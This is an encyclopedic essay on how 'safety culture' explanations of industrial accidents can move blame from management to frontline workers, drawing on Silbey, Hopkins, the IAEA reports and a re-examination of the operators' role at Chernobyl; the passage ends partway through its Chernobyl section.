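# Blaming frontline workers for organisational failures in the name of safety culture

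## What safety culture means, and how blame can pass through it

Safety culture is the set of priorities, habits and beliefs about safety that people in an organisation share, from its leaders to its operators. Accident investigators, regulators and managers use the term in nuclear power, oil and gas, aviation, health care and spaceflight, mostly to explain why an accident happened or to judge how likely the next one is. Critics, including sociologists and trade unionists, object to its use to assign blame. They argue that when an inquiry or a company attributes an accident to culture, people focus on frontline workers, who have little say over design, staffing or budgets, and overlook those who designed, funded and managed the work.

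Culture framing explains an accident or a risk by people's shared attitudes, values and habits. An investigator who uses it may mean those of the night shift or those of the board of directors. The term has allowed both readings since its early years.

### Origins after Chernobyl

The phrase "safety culture" comes from the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, a panel of experts who advise the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). On 26 April 1986 a reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a test. Soviet experts described the accident to a review meeting in Vienna that August, and the group wrote the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986) the following week. The report traced the accident to operators' errors and rule-breaking in combination with features of the reactor, and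 placed the root cause in the "human element". It asked for better training, audits that would catch complacency, and a constant awareness among all staff of what any departure from procedure could lead to. It added that formal procedures needed the support of a "nuclear safety culture", to be used alongside "the necessary disciplinary measures", but did not define the phrase. The group revised its account of the accident in 1992, in the IAEA's *INSAG-7*.

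In 1988 the IAEA's advisers wrote that safety culture refers to the "personal dedication and accountability of all individuals" whose work bears on the safety of a nuclear plant. The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) widened the definition to the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations as well as individuals, which ensure that nuclear safety issues come first and receive "the attention warranted by their significance". The agency has kept nearly the same wording, but its 2016 version, which ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019) reproduces, covers protection and safety in general and no longer mentions nuclear plants.

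The 1991 document divides safety culture into two parts, a framework that management must provide and the response of staff at all levels to that framework. Much of the text emphasises management's responsibility. It says that safety culture "flows down from actions by the senior management" and that anyone assessing it should start with corporate policy. It calls for enough experienced staff for people to work without undue haste, and for pay incentives that do not reward output at the expense of safety. Other passages emphasise the responsibility of individual workers. The introduction traces almost every problem at a nuclear plant to human error in some form and concludes that individuals "carry heavy responsibility". Operating staff, who "bear the most direct responsibility", are told to forgo shortcuts and to ask themselves a list of questions before each task, beginning with "Do I understand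 the task?" Managers are told to treat errors mainly as a source of experience, to keep discipline for repeated deficiency or gross negligence, and never to apply it in a way that leads people to hide mistakes. A plant manager could use the document to justify either hiring more operators or lecturing the existing ones.

### Culture and climate

Rival definitions followed. *Safety Culture*, a handbook chapter by Reiman and Rollenhagen (2017), surveys them and finds that most treat safety culture as belonging to a group. Individuals have attitudes, but they have no safety culture apart from their co-workers. On that understanding, a company that diagnoses a "poor safety culture" in one injured worker has misused the term. Researchers still dispute which dimensions make up a safety culture, and whether a culture is something an organisation has, which managers can adjust, or something it is.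 The National Academies' *Safety Culture*, a chapter from an American expert committee's study of the offshore oil industry, takes the latter view and warns that culture is hard to change deliberately.

Safety climate is a narrower term than safety culture, and it is what attitude surveys measure. It refers to what workers perceive around them. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia's *Safety Culture and Management*, this means in particular how much concern management shows for safety and what part workers themselves have in controlling risks. The psychologist Dov Zohar published the first study of safety climate in 1980. The factors he identified included the importance of safety training, managers' attitudes to safety and the status of safety committees. Reiman and Rollenhagen report that management's commitment to safety is the most common factor in the many questionnaire studies since then.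 A climate survey is therefore largely a rating of managers by their workers, even when the results are published under the heading of culture.

The results of a safety culture survey depend partly on who answers it. According to the National Academies committee, research consistently finds that senior executives see their organisation's safety culture as stronger than middle managers and frontline employees do. A company that relies on its head office's opinion will tend to think that any problem lies further down. The committee also cites several meta-analyses, studies that pool the results of earlier ones, which link a stronger safety culture to safer behaviour and fewer injuries. But this link doesn't show how many injuries the attitudes themselves prevent, since a well-equipped and well-staffed workplace could produce both good survey scores and few accidents.

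### Active failures and latent conditions

Many investigators now use terms from the British psychologist James Reason to separate the moment of an accident from what came before it. An active failure is an error or violation by someone in direct contact with the work, such as a nurse giving the wrong drug or a train driver passing a red signal. A latent condition is a weakness that design or management built in earlier, such as two drugs in near-identical packaging or a roster that leaves drivers short of sleep, and it can exist for years without doing harm. Reason pictured an organisation's defences as slices of Swiss cheese, one behind another, and an accident as the result of their holes lining up. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide*, a 2023 paper on such diagrams, credits the model with moving attention from a single cause to a broader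 set that includes management.

Reason's argument was practical as well as moral. Nobody can predict which slip will lead to an accident, but managers can look for latent conditions and repair them before anyone gets hurt. He also thought that operators were rarely the main cause of an accident, though their errors often dominate inquiries.

An older model, drawn up in the 1930s by the American safety engineer Herbert Heinrich, shows an accident as a row of five falling dominoes: social environment and ancestry, the fault of the person, the unsafe act or condition, the accident, and the injury. After the first domino, the model places the causes mainly in the person, as *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* (2025) points out, and the assumptions in any such model shape both how an analysis is done and what it finds. An investigator using the domino model will look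 for a careless worker and will usually find one. With the Swiss cheese model, the same investigator still finds the careless worker but then has to ask about the holes in the slices further back.

### The hierarchy of controls

Safety engineers have their own tool for choosing a remedy. The hierarchy of controls ranks safety measures by how well they generally work. In the CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls*, guidance from the US public health agency, it has five levels:

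1. Elimination removes the hazard altogether.
2. Substitution replaces it with something safer, for instance a plant-based ink in place of a solvent-based one.
3. Engineering controls put a barrier, ventilation or some other physical change between the hazard and the worker.
4. Administrative controls alter how people work, through training, job rotation, rest breaks or slower line speeds.
5. Personal protective equipment, such as gloves and goggles, comes last.

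The top three levels work without much human action, whereas training and gloves demand continual effort from workers and their supervisors. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the part of the CDC that studies workplace hazards, describes measures directed at individuals as "the very last resort". According to CDC guidance, engineering controls may cost more to install than rules or gloves but tend to cost less to run, especially when they protect several workers. A manager who has to balance this year's budget therefore has a reason to start with rules and gloves.

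Where a measure sits in the ranking also affects who gets blamed when it fails. A measure near the bottom depends on a worker remembering to do something, so each time it fails, someone has broken a rule. A firm that relies on training and gloves will find after most of its accidents that somebody ignored the training or took off the gloves. Work on culture can still be useful, and NIOSH includes the ranking in its safety-culture course for health-care workers, under the title *Hierarchy of Controls*.

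### One injury, four explanations

In an invented case, a woman on the night shift at a commercial bakery feeds dough through powered rollers. The manufacturer sells a guard that stops the rollers when anyone lifts it, but this machine has none. The maintenance supervisor asked for one last year, and the plant manager refused because he wanted the money for a new oven. She is working alone tonight, though the job needs two people. A written rule requires operators to switch off the machine before they clear a jam, but restarting takes six minutes and everyone on the shift clears jams with the rollers turning. When the dough jams, she reaches in, and the rollers crush her hand.

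| Explanation | What the investigator writes | Remedy that follows | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worker's act | She reached into moving rollers against the rule | Retrain or discipline her | The injured worker |
| The shop's culture | The night shift treats the rule as optional | Safety talks and observation on the line, or different conduct by supervisors | The shift, or those who run it |
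| The missing guard | Nothing stood between her hand and the rollers | Fit the guard | Whoever buys and installs equipment |
| The decision | The plant manager refused the guard and left one person to do two people's work | Change how the plant decides on safety spending and staffing | The plant manager and those above him |

All four explanations are true. She would probably have kept her hand that night if any one of the conditions had been absent, so we can't choose between them on accuracy alone. They differ in which later injuries acting on them would prevent. After retraining she may never reach in again, but a colleague working alone, with a jam and an order running late, would be in the same position she was in. The guard would protect that colleague whatever his attitude, but it would do nothing about the unguarded slicer in the next room. Changing how the plant decides on spending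 would address the slicer and the staffing too, but it would be slower, and harder to check than a guard, which an inspector can see.

Two employers could both write "poor safety culture" in an accident report and mean different things. One would take it as a reason for behaviour-based safety, a kind of programme in which observers record workers' safe and unsafe acts and give feedback or rewards. The other would notice that supervisors walked past turning rollers every night without saying anything, that the plant manager had given an oven priority over a guard, and that workers on the shift had concluded production mattered more than safety.

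Suppose instead that the machine had its guard and the worker had wedged it open for a bet. Her own act would then explain much more of what happened, and an investigator who wrote only about management would be excusing her. But the CDC guidance lists tamper resistance as a feature of good engineering controls, so the designer would also bear some responsibility. Tracing what happened to management decisions does not always identify a responsible person either. The plant manager can reply that head office fixed his budget, and head office can point to its lenders. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for an outcome to which many people contributed a little.

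### Three questions for every case

One can trace blame in a real case by asking who caused the event according to the official account, who is told to change, and who is penalised. These may be different people. The bakery might announce that "our culture" failed, which implicates everybody, but retrain only the night shift and withhold the injured woman's bonus while the plant manager keeps his. Anyone who read only the announcement would think the whole company had accepted responsibility.

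Two cases from Japan show how vague the word culture is. Onagawa was the nuclear plant closest to the epicentre of the 2011 earthquake, and Reiman and Rollenhagen attribute its safe shutdown to a strong safety culture. Most of what they describe is the work of the company's leadership. Before construction began, the plant's owner, Tohoku Electric, studied the literature and interviewed local people. It estimated that past tsunamis there had averaged about 3 metres, then built the plant 14.8 metres above sea level. Yanosuke Hirai, a vice-president, was adamant about protection against natural disasters. Culture in this account means senior people who made a costly decision to build on a high site, which kept out the 14.3-metre wave in 2011.

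At Fukushima Daiichi, where the same tsunami led to a nuclear disaster, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, the chairman of an investigating commission, used the idea of culture very differently. He called the accident "Made in Japan" and traced it to national habits such as obedience and a reluctance to question authority. He added that other Japanese people in the same positions might well have produced the same result. He also wrote of negligence and of people who bore responsibility, but attributing an accident to a whole nation's culture gives no one in particular a reason to change.

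People who support the idea of safety culture also worry that it can be used to put the burden on workers. The National Academies committee, which wanted to strengthen safety culture offshore, passed on a warning from other scholars that programmes to change behaviour should not shift responsibility for safety from management to workers, or serve as a cheap substitute for investment in safer facilities. The warning shows that specialists consider the danger real, but not how often it happens.

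Evidence on whether talk of safety culture shifts blame onto workers comes in several kinds, each with its own weakness. Sociologists have argued that such talk moves responsibility downwards. Official investigators have sometimes revised their own findings or contradicted a company's, which shows how much explanations of the same accident can differ. Outcome studies count injuries before and after a behaviour programme, but they depend on workers reporting those injuries. Unions have gathered testimony about discipline after accidents, which is better evidence that it happens than of how often. Experimenters can vary what people read about an accident and see whom they blame, but the participants have no job or budget at stake. Court and dismissal records identify who was penalised, but only in cases that somebody pursued. Hospitals and software companies have tried policies that limit blame,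 and researchers can examine the results. AI developers now publish explanations of their own incidents, but the organisation under scrutiny often writes the account.

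## The sociological argument about culture and responsibility

In *Taming Prometheus* (2009), a review of scholarly and journalistic writing on safety culture, the MIT sociologist Susan Silbey argues that talk of safety culture moves responsibility downwards. People who recommend a better safety culture are also allocating responsibility, she argues, whether or not they intend to. When a company names culture as both the cause of a disaster and the cure, attention settles on low-level workers, and differences in interest and power among the company's members are overlooked. Silbey says that talk about culture often has this effect, "although it need not". She bases her case partly on what researchers mean by culture and partly on a history of who has borne the cost of accidents since the nineteenth century.

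### Culture as attitude

Many of the engineers, psychologists and management researchers in Silbey's review treat culture as a set of attitudes that causes people to behave safely or unsafely. She calls this "culture as causal attitude". Researchers who hold this view have to measure the attitudes, usually with a questionnaire.

Safety culture questionnaires shift responsibility onto frontline workers through a few steps, which Silbey leaves partly implicit. A culture belongs to a group, but only individuals can answer a questionnaire, so the researcher averages their answers and calls the average the culture. A low average then looks like a shortcoming of the people who answered, and the obvious remedy is to change their attitudes through training or a campaign. Most of the people this reaches are operators, since a plant has far more of them than directors and they work closest to the hazard.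 As a result, a study of the whole organisation ends with tasks for its lowest-ranked members. One of Silbey's examples is BP, which relied on attitude surveys in its own inquiry into the 2005 explosion at its Texas City refinery.

A low average on a climate questionnaire could be read as a criticism of managers as easily as of workers, since the questions are largely about managers. Silbey gives this point little weight, but her complaint about definitions is harder to answer. She quotes a 2002 definition that Zhang and colleagues drew from dozens of earlier uses, in which safety culture includes how far people "commit to personal responsibility for safety". The definition covers everyone at every level, but a director can meet that commitment by signing a policy, while a pipefitter has to meet it on every shift with whatever tools the director has paid for.

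### Culture as design, and culture as habit

Other researchers in the review say less about attitudes and more about how to organise work, a view Silbey calls culture as engineered organisation. They look to high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers, nuclear submarines and air traffic control, which run hazardous technology with very few accidents. They attribute this record to backup systems, constant training, and a habit of letting the people nearest a problem decide how to handle it. Silbey finds this work less crude than the attitude surveys, but objects that it still assumes culture is uniform across an organisation and can be designed from above. She adds that when an organisation with all the right features has an accident, these researchers tend to blame poor management or revise their criteria for reliability.

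Her main evidence against them comes from the political scientist Scott Sagan, who searched declassified archives in the early 1990s to find out why no American nuclear weapon had ever gone off by accident. He found repeated near misses, including the crash of a bomber carrying four nuclear bombs near Thule Air Base in Greenland in January 1968. The conventional explosives in all four bombs detonated, but without a nuclear explosion. Such bombers flew as a backup to missiles on land and in submarines, so a measure meant to add security had caused the crash. Officers learned little from one incident to the next, partly because rival services kept information from each other and feared publicity.

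Silbey herself sees culture as emergent and indeterminate. People produce it through what they do every day, it shapes what they do next, and nobody can install it or predict exactly what it will lead to. She cites studies such as Thomas Beamish's account of the Guadalupe Dunes in California, where oil leaked from an oil field for 38 years. The agencies responsible knew how to deal with sudden spills but had no category for a slow one, so they treated it as routine. When oil appeared in the sea, they reclassified the leak as an emergency and applied emergency methods that didn't suit it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found that NASA staff similarly put odd signals into familiar categories before the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia. People have to categorise in this way to get any work done. If ordinary habits of mind can produce a disaster, finding one careless employee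 explains very little of it, and a campaign for better attitudes can't guarantee that there won't be another disaster.

### Power and conflicting interests

Silbey thinks the most striking feature of the literature promoting safety culture may be how rarely it mentions power, conflict or inequality. Its advocates want senior managers to use their authority to change the organisation from the top, but overlook how the same authority can stop subordinates from being heard. Lower-level workers often know about a hazard first but cannot persuade anyone above them, a problem that both Vaughan and the anthropologist Constance Perin documented. Silbey adds that the decline of trade unions has removed one way for workers to press their concerns.

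Advocates also tend to assume that everyone in a company wants the same thing. Henriqson and colleagues observe in *The constitution and effects of safety culture as an object* that the call for a "good safety culture" often presupposes that people agree about risk. Everyone gains from fewer accidents, but not equally. A manager who covers a vacancy with overtime maintains output by having a tired operator work a twelfth hour. If the company describes the resulting accident as a lapse in shared values, it leaves out this conflict of interest.

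Stian Antonsen, a Norwegian safety researcher, made the same complaint in his 2009 article "Safety Culture and the Issue of Power", writing that research on organisations rarely deals with power. *Revisiting the issue of power in safety research*, a later chapter that returns to his article, draws attention to meetings where groups with different expertise and vocabulary have to settle ill-defined questions of safety. At such a meeting, a fitter who says that a valve feels wrong may have to argue against an engineer with a calculation, and the outcome can depend as much on rank as on the condition of the valve.

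Myers, Nyce and Dekker (2014), in *Setting culture apart*, give an example from hospitals. To prevent surgical errors, some hospitals train nurses and junior doctors to question the senior surgeon and train surgeons to accept it. But the junior doctors still need letters of recommendation from those surgeons to advance, so speaking up may hurt their careers despite the training. If a junior doctor then stays silent and a patient suffers, the hospital can point to the training and ask why the doctor didn't speak up.

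### From shared risk back to individual responsibility

Silbey's historical argument begins before the late nineteenth century, when whoever had been imprudent bore the cost of an industrial injury. For an injured worker, this often meant bearing it alone. Over the following decades, governments, insurers and trade unions built a system of workplace regulation, workers' compensation, pensions and insurance. It spread the cost of an accident across a firm, an industry or a nation, with less concern for whose carelessness had caused it. Silbey borrows the French historian François Ewald's idea that responsibility became a matter of where society judged it fair to place the cost.

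Spreading the cost also gave powerful institutions a reason to prevent accidents. Fire insurers who wanted to pay fewer claims set up the first fire departments and founded Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical appliances. Silbey claims only that the system distributed the costs and kept several parties with competing interests watching each other, not that it prevented most harm.

In Silbey's account, this arrangement began to break down in the United States in the 1980s. Politicians deregulated, campaigners and judges sought to limit injury lawsuits, unions shrank, and insurers came to earn more from investments than from selling cover. Talk of safety culture spread in the same years. Silbey connects the two through responsibilisation, the shifting of responsibility for a risk from an institution to individuals. She takes the term from the sociologist Ronen Shamir, who describes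 it as predisposing people to assume responsibility for their own actions. A worker who has accepted this responsibility will police her own conduct and take the blame when something goes wrong.

Silbey describes the link between safety culture and deregulation as an "elective affinity", Max Weber's phrase for things that suit each other and tend to appear together. She doesn't claim that people who promote safety culture want deregulation, or that either trend produced the other. Her evidence for the timing is a search of news, academic and engineering databases, which found more than 2,250 articles mentioning safety culture between 2000 and 2007, against 570 in the ten years before and none before 1980. Those figures show that the phrase became popular, but not what people used it to say. Chernobyl and the nuclear industry's response to it would also account for much of the growth, as would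 the tendency of consultants and regulators to copy one another.

### Where the critics disagree

Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who has written on several industrial disasters, shares Silbey's worry about blame but rejects much of her theory. In *The Use and Abuse of "Culture"* (2018), he uses the point that culture belongs to groups to criticise a company that wanted safety to be a "core personal value" of each employee. The company extended its safety programme to the home, reasoning that real commitment would continue outside work. Hopkins replies that a worker may follow every rule on site and then spend the weekend with a hang-gliding club whose members admire risk. The attitude changes with the group, so an employer that treats it as a personal trait misunderstands what it is trying to change.

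Hopkins defines culture as "the way we do things around here" and argues that structures created by leaders determine most of it. His best example is the railway network around Sydney, where a train accident killed several people in 1999. The inquiry found that a culture of running on time, which encouraged speeding, was one of the causes. Senior managers received punctuality figures twice a day, after each peak. Drivers faced monitoring and sanctions when they ran late, and many staff worked solely on keeping trains on time. An investigator who looked only at the drivers would have written about their speed. Hopkins uses the concept of culture to extend the explanation to the managers who built this system, and then to the politicians and public who were pressing for punctual trains.

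Hopkins therefore accepts culture as a description but distrusts it as an explanation. Saying that a workforce has "a culture of casual compliance" summarises many small breaches and prompts investigators to ask why they happen. The causes may include poor supervision, unworkable procedures or bonuses for speed. But calling that culture the root cause ends the enquiry and leads almost inevitably to blaming the people concerned. In a 2018 talk, also titled *The use and abuse of culture*, Hopkins added that people seem to lose interest in understanding an accident once they have someone to blame, though he wasn't sure why.

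Hopkins and Silbey disagree about whether managers can shape a culture. He thinks that writers who treat emergent and managed cultures as opposites, including Silbey, confuse what culture is with where it comes from. On a building site where everyone wears a hard hat and nobody wears a harness at height, management has probably produced the first habit and the workers the second. He also thinks managers can act quickly. Shell was worried about the death rate in Korean shipyards, and when it ordered several vessels there it insisted that the yard dismiss managers after fatal accidents. Hopkins reports that safety then improved dramatically, but he gives no figures and heard the story through the company. If the story is accurate, this culture change programme put managers' jobs at risk.

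Silbey would expect less from such efforts. She thinks safety depends less on better management than on what she calls countervailing power, the capacity of unions, courts and regulators to resist management. Hopkins comes closer to her view when he asks why chief executives now care about safety. He doubts that they are morally better than their predecessors and points instead to public anger and the threat of prosecution.

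Myers and colleagues object to the definition of culture that Hopkins prefers, which is the way people do things. They argue that this definition takes in hierarchy, job roles, technology and behaviour, so it becomes hard to say what is not culture. Because it also merges beliefs with behaviour, nobody can find out whether beliefs affect behaviour. They say the concept lost precision as safety researchers borrowed it from sociology and anthropology and broadened it. They would reserve the word for shared meanings, norms and beliefs, and study hierarchy and staffing separately. They also suggest that safety researchers may have turned to culture because examining people in power is difficult and risky.

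The disagreement affects what an investigator would write. Under Hopkins's definition, short staffing that has become routine is part of a plant's culture, so a report on culture should cover it. Myers and colleagues would have the investigator list it under structure. Their approach makes it harder to pass off short staffing as a matter of attitude, but Hopkins's is easier to explain to a manager. Hopkins would drop the term "safety culture" altogether, partly because users cannot agree whether every organisation has one or only the good ones do. Myers and colleagues would keep the idea of culture and use it more strictly. *How safety culture can make us think* (Le Coze, 2019) describes a related dispute, between those who interpret cultures and those who want to use them, that occupied the field from about the late 1980s to the mid-2000s.

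### What the 1991 report asks, and of whom

The obvious defence of safety culture is that it began as a demand on the people in charge. The IAEA's 1991 report *Safety Culture* (INSAG-4) gives this claim considerable support. The advisers who wrote it addressed it "especially to the senior management" of organisations whose work affects nuclear safety, and set out duties from the top down.

| Who | What the 1991 report expects of them |
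|---|---|
| Governments | To give regulators "sufficient staff, funding and powers" and protect them from undue interference |
| Corporate leaders | To set up the management structure and allocate resources, both "primary responsibilities at corporate policy level" |
| Plant managers | To create working practices that foster safe attitudes, and to ensure that staff are competent |
| Individual staff | To follow procedures, stop and think when a problem arises, and seek help if necessary |

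The advisers also explain the order. "Policies promoted at a high level create the working environment and condition individual behaviour", they write, and formal responsibility for a plant's safety lies with the organisation that operates it. Anyone who cites the report to explain an accident by operators' attitudes alone ignores most of it. The first row of the table also fits poorly with Silbey's history, because in it the advisers ask governments for stronger regulators in the years when, on her account, regulators had withdrawn and talk of culture was taking their place.

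Her reading has some support in the text. The advisers call the section on individuals "especially important", because safety culture "particularly concerns individual performance". They ask senior managers to check that the firm assesses people's attitudes to safety when it hires and promotes them. The same combination appears in the IAEA's later Harmonised Safety Culture Model, which World Nuclear News describes in *IAEA launches tool for enhancing safety culture*. The model's exemplary behaviours include individual responsibility, a questioning attitude and responsibilities for decision-making, and the agency presents the model as a systemic approach.

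People who use the term "safety culture" also often look beyond individual workers. Reiman and Rollenhagen say the term is meant to capture how social and organisational conditions affect safety. Even in Silbey's article, the outside panel that examined BP's refineries used the term throughout to fault the company's leadership.

### "Must" and "tends to"

None of these critics claims that culture framing must put the blame on frontline workers, as opposed to tending to, and Silbey expressly disowns that stronger claim. One clear case of someone explaining an accident by culture and blaming the leadership would refute it. The Sydney railway inquiry is such a case, as Hopkins tells it.

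To test whether cultural explanations of accidents tend to put the blame on frontline workers, a researcher would need a set of accidents chosen without regard to who was blamed. For each one, she would record whether investigators explained it by culture, whom they named as the cause, whom they told to change and whom the employer punished. She would also need similar accidents that investigators had explained in other terms, because a high rate of blame in reports about culture might simply be the normal rate. Silbey's closing example, which predates the idea of safety culture, suggests that it might be. When an air pump exploded during a demonstration before the Royal Society in seventeenth-century England, assistants and craftsmen were blamed and the gentlemen scientists were not.

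Silbey's analysis of the concept shows how a company might get from a survey to a reprimand, but not how many companies do. She selected her cases as illustrations, and some fit her thesis loosely. After the 1984 Bhopal disaster in India, a spokesman for American chemical manufacturers contrasted the "safety culture" of the United States with that of other countries. This blamed a nation rather than frontline workers, and it soon looked foolish, because a sister plant in West Virginia had a similar accident eight months later. Silbey also says that the judge who investigated the 1988 Clapham Junction rail crash, which killed 35 people, aimed his recommendations at the labourers. But she quotes him as calling for better recruitment and training and "an end to excessive overtime". Managers control recruitment, and they decide how many people to employ and so how much overtime the work requires.

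Events in the Norwegian oil industry come closer to testing the tendency. In 2001 the regulator required companies to promote a sound "health, environment and safety culture". Bye, Rosness and Røyrvik (2015), in *'Culture' as a tool and stumbling block for learning*, examined the regulator's documents and interviewed six of its staff. The staff said they had been concerned with management and the working environment, but that companies had responded with compliance programmes aimed at individual workers' attitudes and behaviour. Surprised and disappointed by this, the staff later rewrote the requirement. The guidance to the 2011 version describes culture as "not an individual quality" and makes management's conduct a key element.

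The regulator contributed to the result. In 2001 it wrote of getting everyone in the industry to take on responsibility for safety. In a report on a fatal offshore lifting accident in December 2000, its investigators wrote that a culture had developed which accepted breaches of basic lifting rules. Bye and colleagues point out that this comes close to explaining rule-breaking by a habit of rule-breaking, and that it doesn't identify who let the habit develop. They suggest that reports linking poor culture with broken rules may have encouraged companies to concentrate on enforcing the rules.

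In Norway, a regulator appears to have asked companies for better management but received programmes for workers instead. The evidence comes from six of the regulator's employees, who were recalling events from a decade earlier and had a reason to attribute the misunderstanding to the companies. Bye and colleagues add that some answers seemed to echo a 2008 doctoral thesis on the subject. The interviews also cannot show whether the companies would have run the same programmes under another name if the regulator had never mentioned culture.

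## How the official account of Chernobyl changed between 1986 and 1992

In its 1986 report on Chernobyl, known as INSAG-1, the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), the panel that introduced the phrase "safety culture", largely accepted the Soviet view that the plant's operators had caused the explosion by breaking rules. By the time it published the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7, the group had learned that some of those rules had never existed and that the Soviet delegates had left a fault in the reactor out of their 1986 account.

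### The account given in Vienna

On 21 May 1986, less than four weeks after the explosion, the IAEA's governors decided to call a meeting of experts, and they wanted the results before they met again in September. The Soviet delegates arrived in Vienna on 25 August with a report of about 400 pages, *The Accident at the Chernobyl' Nuclear Power Plant and Its Consequences* (1986). The USSR State Committee on the Utilization of Atomic Energy had compiled it, drawing on the conclusions of a government commission. Its length and detail impressed foreign specialists. An American review of it, *Accident at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant and its consequences*, called the Soviets "quite open" and the meeting "a complete disclosure".

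According to Soviet experts, the prime cause was "an extremely improbable combination of violations of instructions and operating rules" by the unit's staff. They acknowledged that the reactor could become unstable, but argued that the staff had brought it into that condition. Valery Legasov, a chemist and deputy director of the Kurchatov Institute of Atomic Energy in Moscow, led the Soviet delegation in Vienna. He conceded there that the design had a defect, but described it as the designers' failure to foresee how foolishly the operators would behave. He took a wider view in memoirs that *Pravda* published after his suicide in 1988, treating the accident as the culmination of decades of economic mismanagement.

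In INSAG-7 the advisers acknowledged that they had lacked the evidence to judge whether the rules the operators had supposedly broken suited the reactor. They had found the Soviet explanation plausible and had not tried to work out alternatives, though they had warned in 1986 that it would be surprising if every detail proved correct. The IAEA's catalogue describes INSAG-1 as an "agreed report" that the Soviet team prepared jointly with the advisers. Legasov's institute was the reactor's "scientific manager" and shared responsibility for the physics behind the design, so people with a stake in the answer helped to write the international account.

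Soviet specialists had already proposed a different explanation. V. P. Volkov, who headed the Kurchatov Institute's research group on the safety of this type of plant, wrote to the institute's director on 1 May 1986, five days after the explosion. He blamed a badly designed core and a poor understanding of its physics, and cleared the staff. By 9 May he had also written to the country's leaders. At the end of May, experts from the Ministry of Power named the faulty design of the control rods among the causes. In June an interdepartmental council chaired by Volkov's director, A. P. Aleksandrov, met twice and attributed the accident solely to staff errors. This history comes from a commission that the Soviet nuclear regulator set up in 1990 under N. A. Shteynberg. The commission's report is an annex to INSAG-7.

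### Why shutting down the reactor could speed it up

In a reactor, neutrons split uranium atoms, which release more neutrons. Reactivity is positive when this chain reaction is growing and negative when it is dying away. Chernobyl's Unit 4 was an RBMK, a Soviet reactor type in which graphite slows the neutrons so that they split uranium more readily, and water flowing through more than 1,600 channels carries off the heat.

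The water also absorbs some neutrons. When it boils, it forms steam bubbles, called voids, which absorb far fewer. The void coefficient is the change in reactivity for a given change in the proportion of steam. If it is positive, more steam speeds up the reaction, which produces more heat and therefore more steam.

In an RBMK the void coefficient depended on the state of the core. Physicists compare large changes in reactivity with β, the fraction of neutrons that emerge after a short delay. If reactivity rises above one β, the reaction no longer depends on the delayed neutrons and can multiply in a fraction of a second. Calculations after the accident showed that losing all the water would change reactivity by about −2β in a core of fresh fuel, which is safe, and by +4β to +5β in a core of well-used fuel. The design documents had given a negative coefficient for both cores. Unit 4 had started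 with about 240 fixed absorbers to hold the reaction down. The designers allowed operators to remove these as the fuel burnt, which extracted more energy from it. By April 1986 only one was left.

Operators controlled the reaction mainly with 211 rods that absorb neutrons. Most rods had a length of graphite, called a displacer, hanging below the absorbing section. It kept water out of the channel when the rod was up, which made each movement of the rod more effective. Popular accounts call these rods "graphite-tipped", but the graphite was about 4.5 metres long in a core 7 metres high. When the rod was fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water below it. As the rod descended, the graphite pushed that water out of the bottom of the core before any absorber arrived. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction there sped up.

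Engineers call an emergency shutdown a scram and this effect a positive scram. The effect did little harm if many rods were already partly inserted, because their absorbers began to work at once. It was dangerous when operators had raised nearly all of them. The rods took 18 seconds to travel the full distance, which gave the reaction in the lower core time to grow. After the accident, engineers cut this to 12 seconds and added a separate set of rods that acts within 2.5 seconds.

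The operating reactivity margin is the number of fully inserted rods that would have the same effect as all the rods then in the core. The rules at Chernobyl required at least 26 in normal running and an immediate shutdown at 15. Later calculations showed what the number meant for safety:

| Margin when the operator presses the emergency button | Effect of the descending rods |
|---|---|
| About 30 rods | Strong reduction in reactivity |
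| About 15 rods | A reduction of less than 1β in the first six seconds |
| 7 rods | An increase in reactivity for the first eight seconds |

A low margin also made the void coefficient more strongly positive. The operators knew none of this. They had learned to use the margin to keep power evenly spread across a very large core, and the operating procedures described it the same way. They could not check the margin quickly, because the equipment that calculated it was about 50 metres from the control console and took 10 to 15 minutes to run through its measurements.

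### The night of the test

The staff were testing a safety measure that the reactor's chief designer had proposed. If a plant lost outside power, its turbines would go on spinning for a while, and the electricity they generated might keep the cooling pumps running. Engineers should have proved this before Unit 4 began commercial operation, but the unit started up in December 1983 without the test.

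The operators began reducing power on 25 April 1986. At 14:00 the grid controller in Kiev asked them to wait, and the reactor ran at about half power until 23:10. At reduced power a reactor accumulates xenon, a gas that absorbs neutrons, and operators have to raise control rods to compensate. At 00:28 on 26 April, during a switch between automatic control systems, power fell to about 30 megawatts, although the test required 700. The staff raised more rods and steadied the reactor at 200 megawatts, about 6 per cent of full power.

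The test started at 01:23:04, and for about half a minute nothing alarming happened. At 01:23:40 the senior reactor control engineer pressed the emergency button. Three seconds later, alarms registered a runaway rise in power, and six seconds after that, a signal showed pressure rising in the space around the core, a sign that a fuel channel had burst. The commission found nothing in the recorded readings that required him to press the button and could not establish why he did, though he may have been ending the test.

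The advisers did not claim to be certain of this sequence. Three computer models in a second Soviet report, also annexed to INSAG-7, gave a peak power between 3.5 and about 80 times the starting level, and none reproduced the alarms at three seconds. INSAG thought that the descending rods had probably been decisive, but that a failed pump or a burst fuel channel could have set off almost the same accident. It concluded that the exact trigger mattered less than the existence of a defect that could have caused the accident.

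### The charges against the operators, re-examined

INSAG-1 listed the operators' violations, and for INSAG-7 the group re-examined them using the plant's rules and the Soviet commission's findings.

Running the reactor below 700 megawatts had seemed one of the operators' gravest violations. In 1986 the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG) wrote that normal safety procedures forbade continuous operation at such low power, relying on oral statements by Soviet experts in the week after the Vienna meeting. No such limit existed in the design, the regulations or the operating instructions. The Soviet commission pointed out that the procedures told staff to reduce power to 200–300 megawatts after certain grid faults, and set no time limit for staying there. The authorities introduced the 700-megawatt rule after the accident. INSAG thought the rule should have existed earlier, but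 this was now a criticism of those who wrote the rules rather than of the operators.

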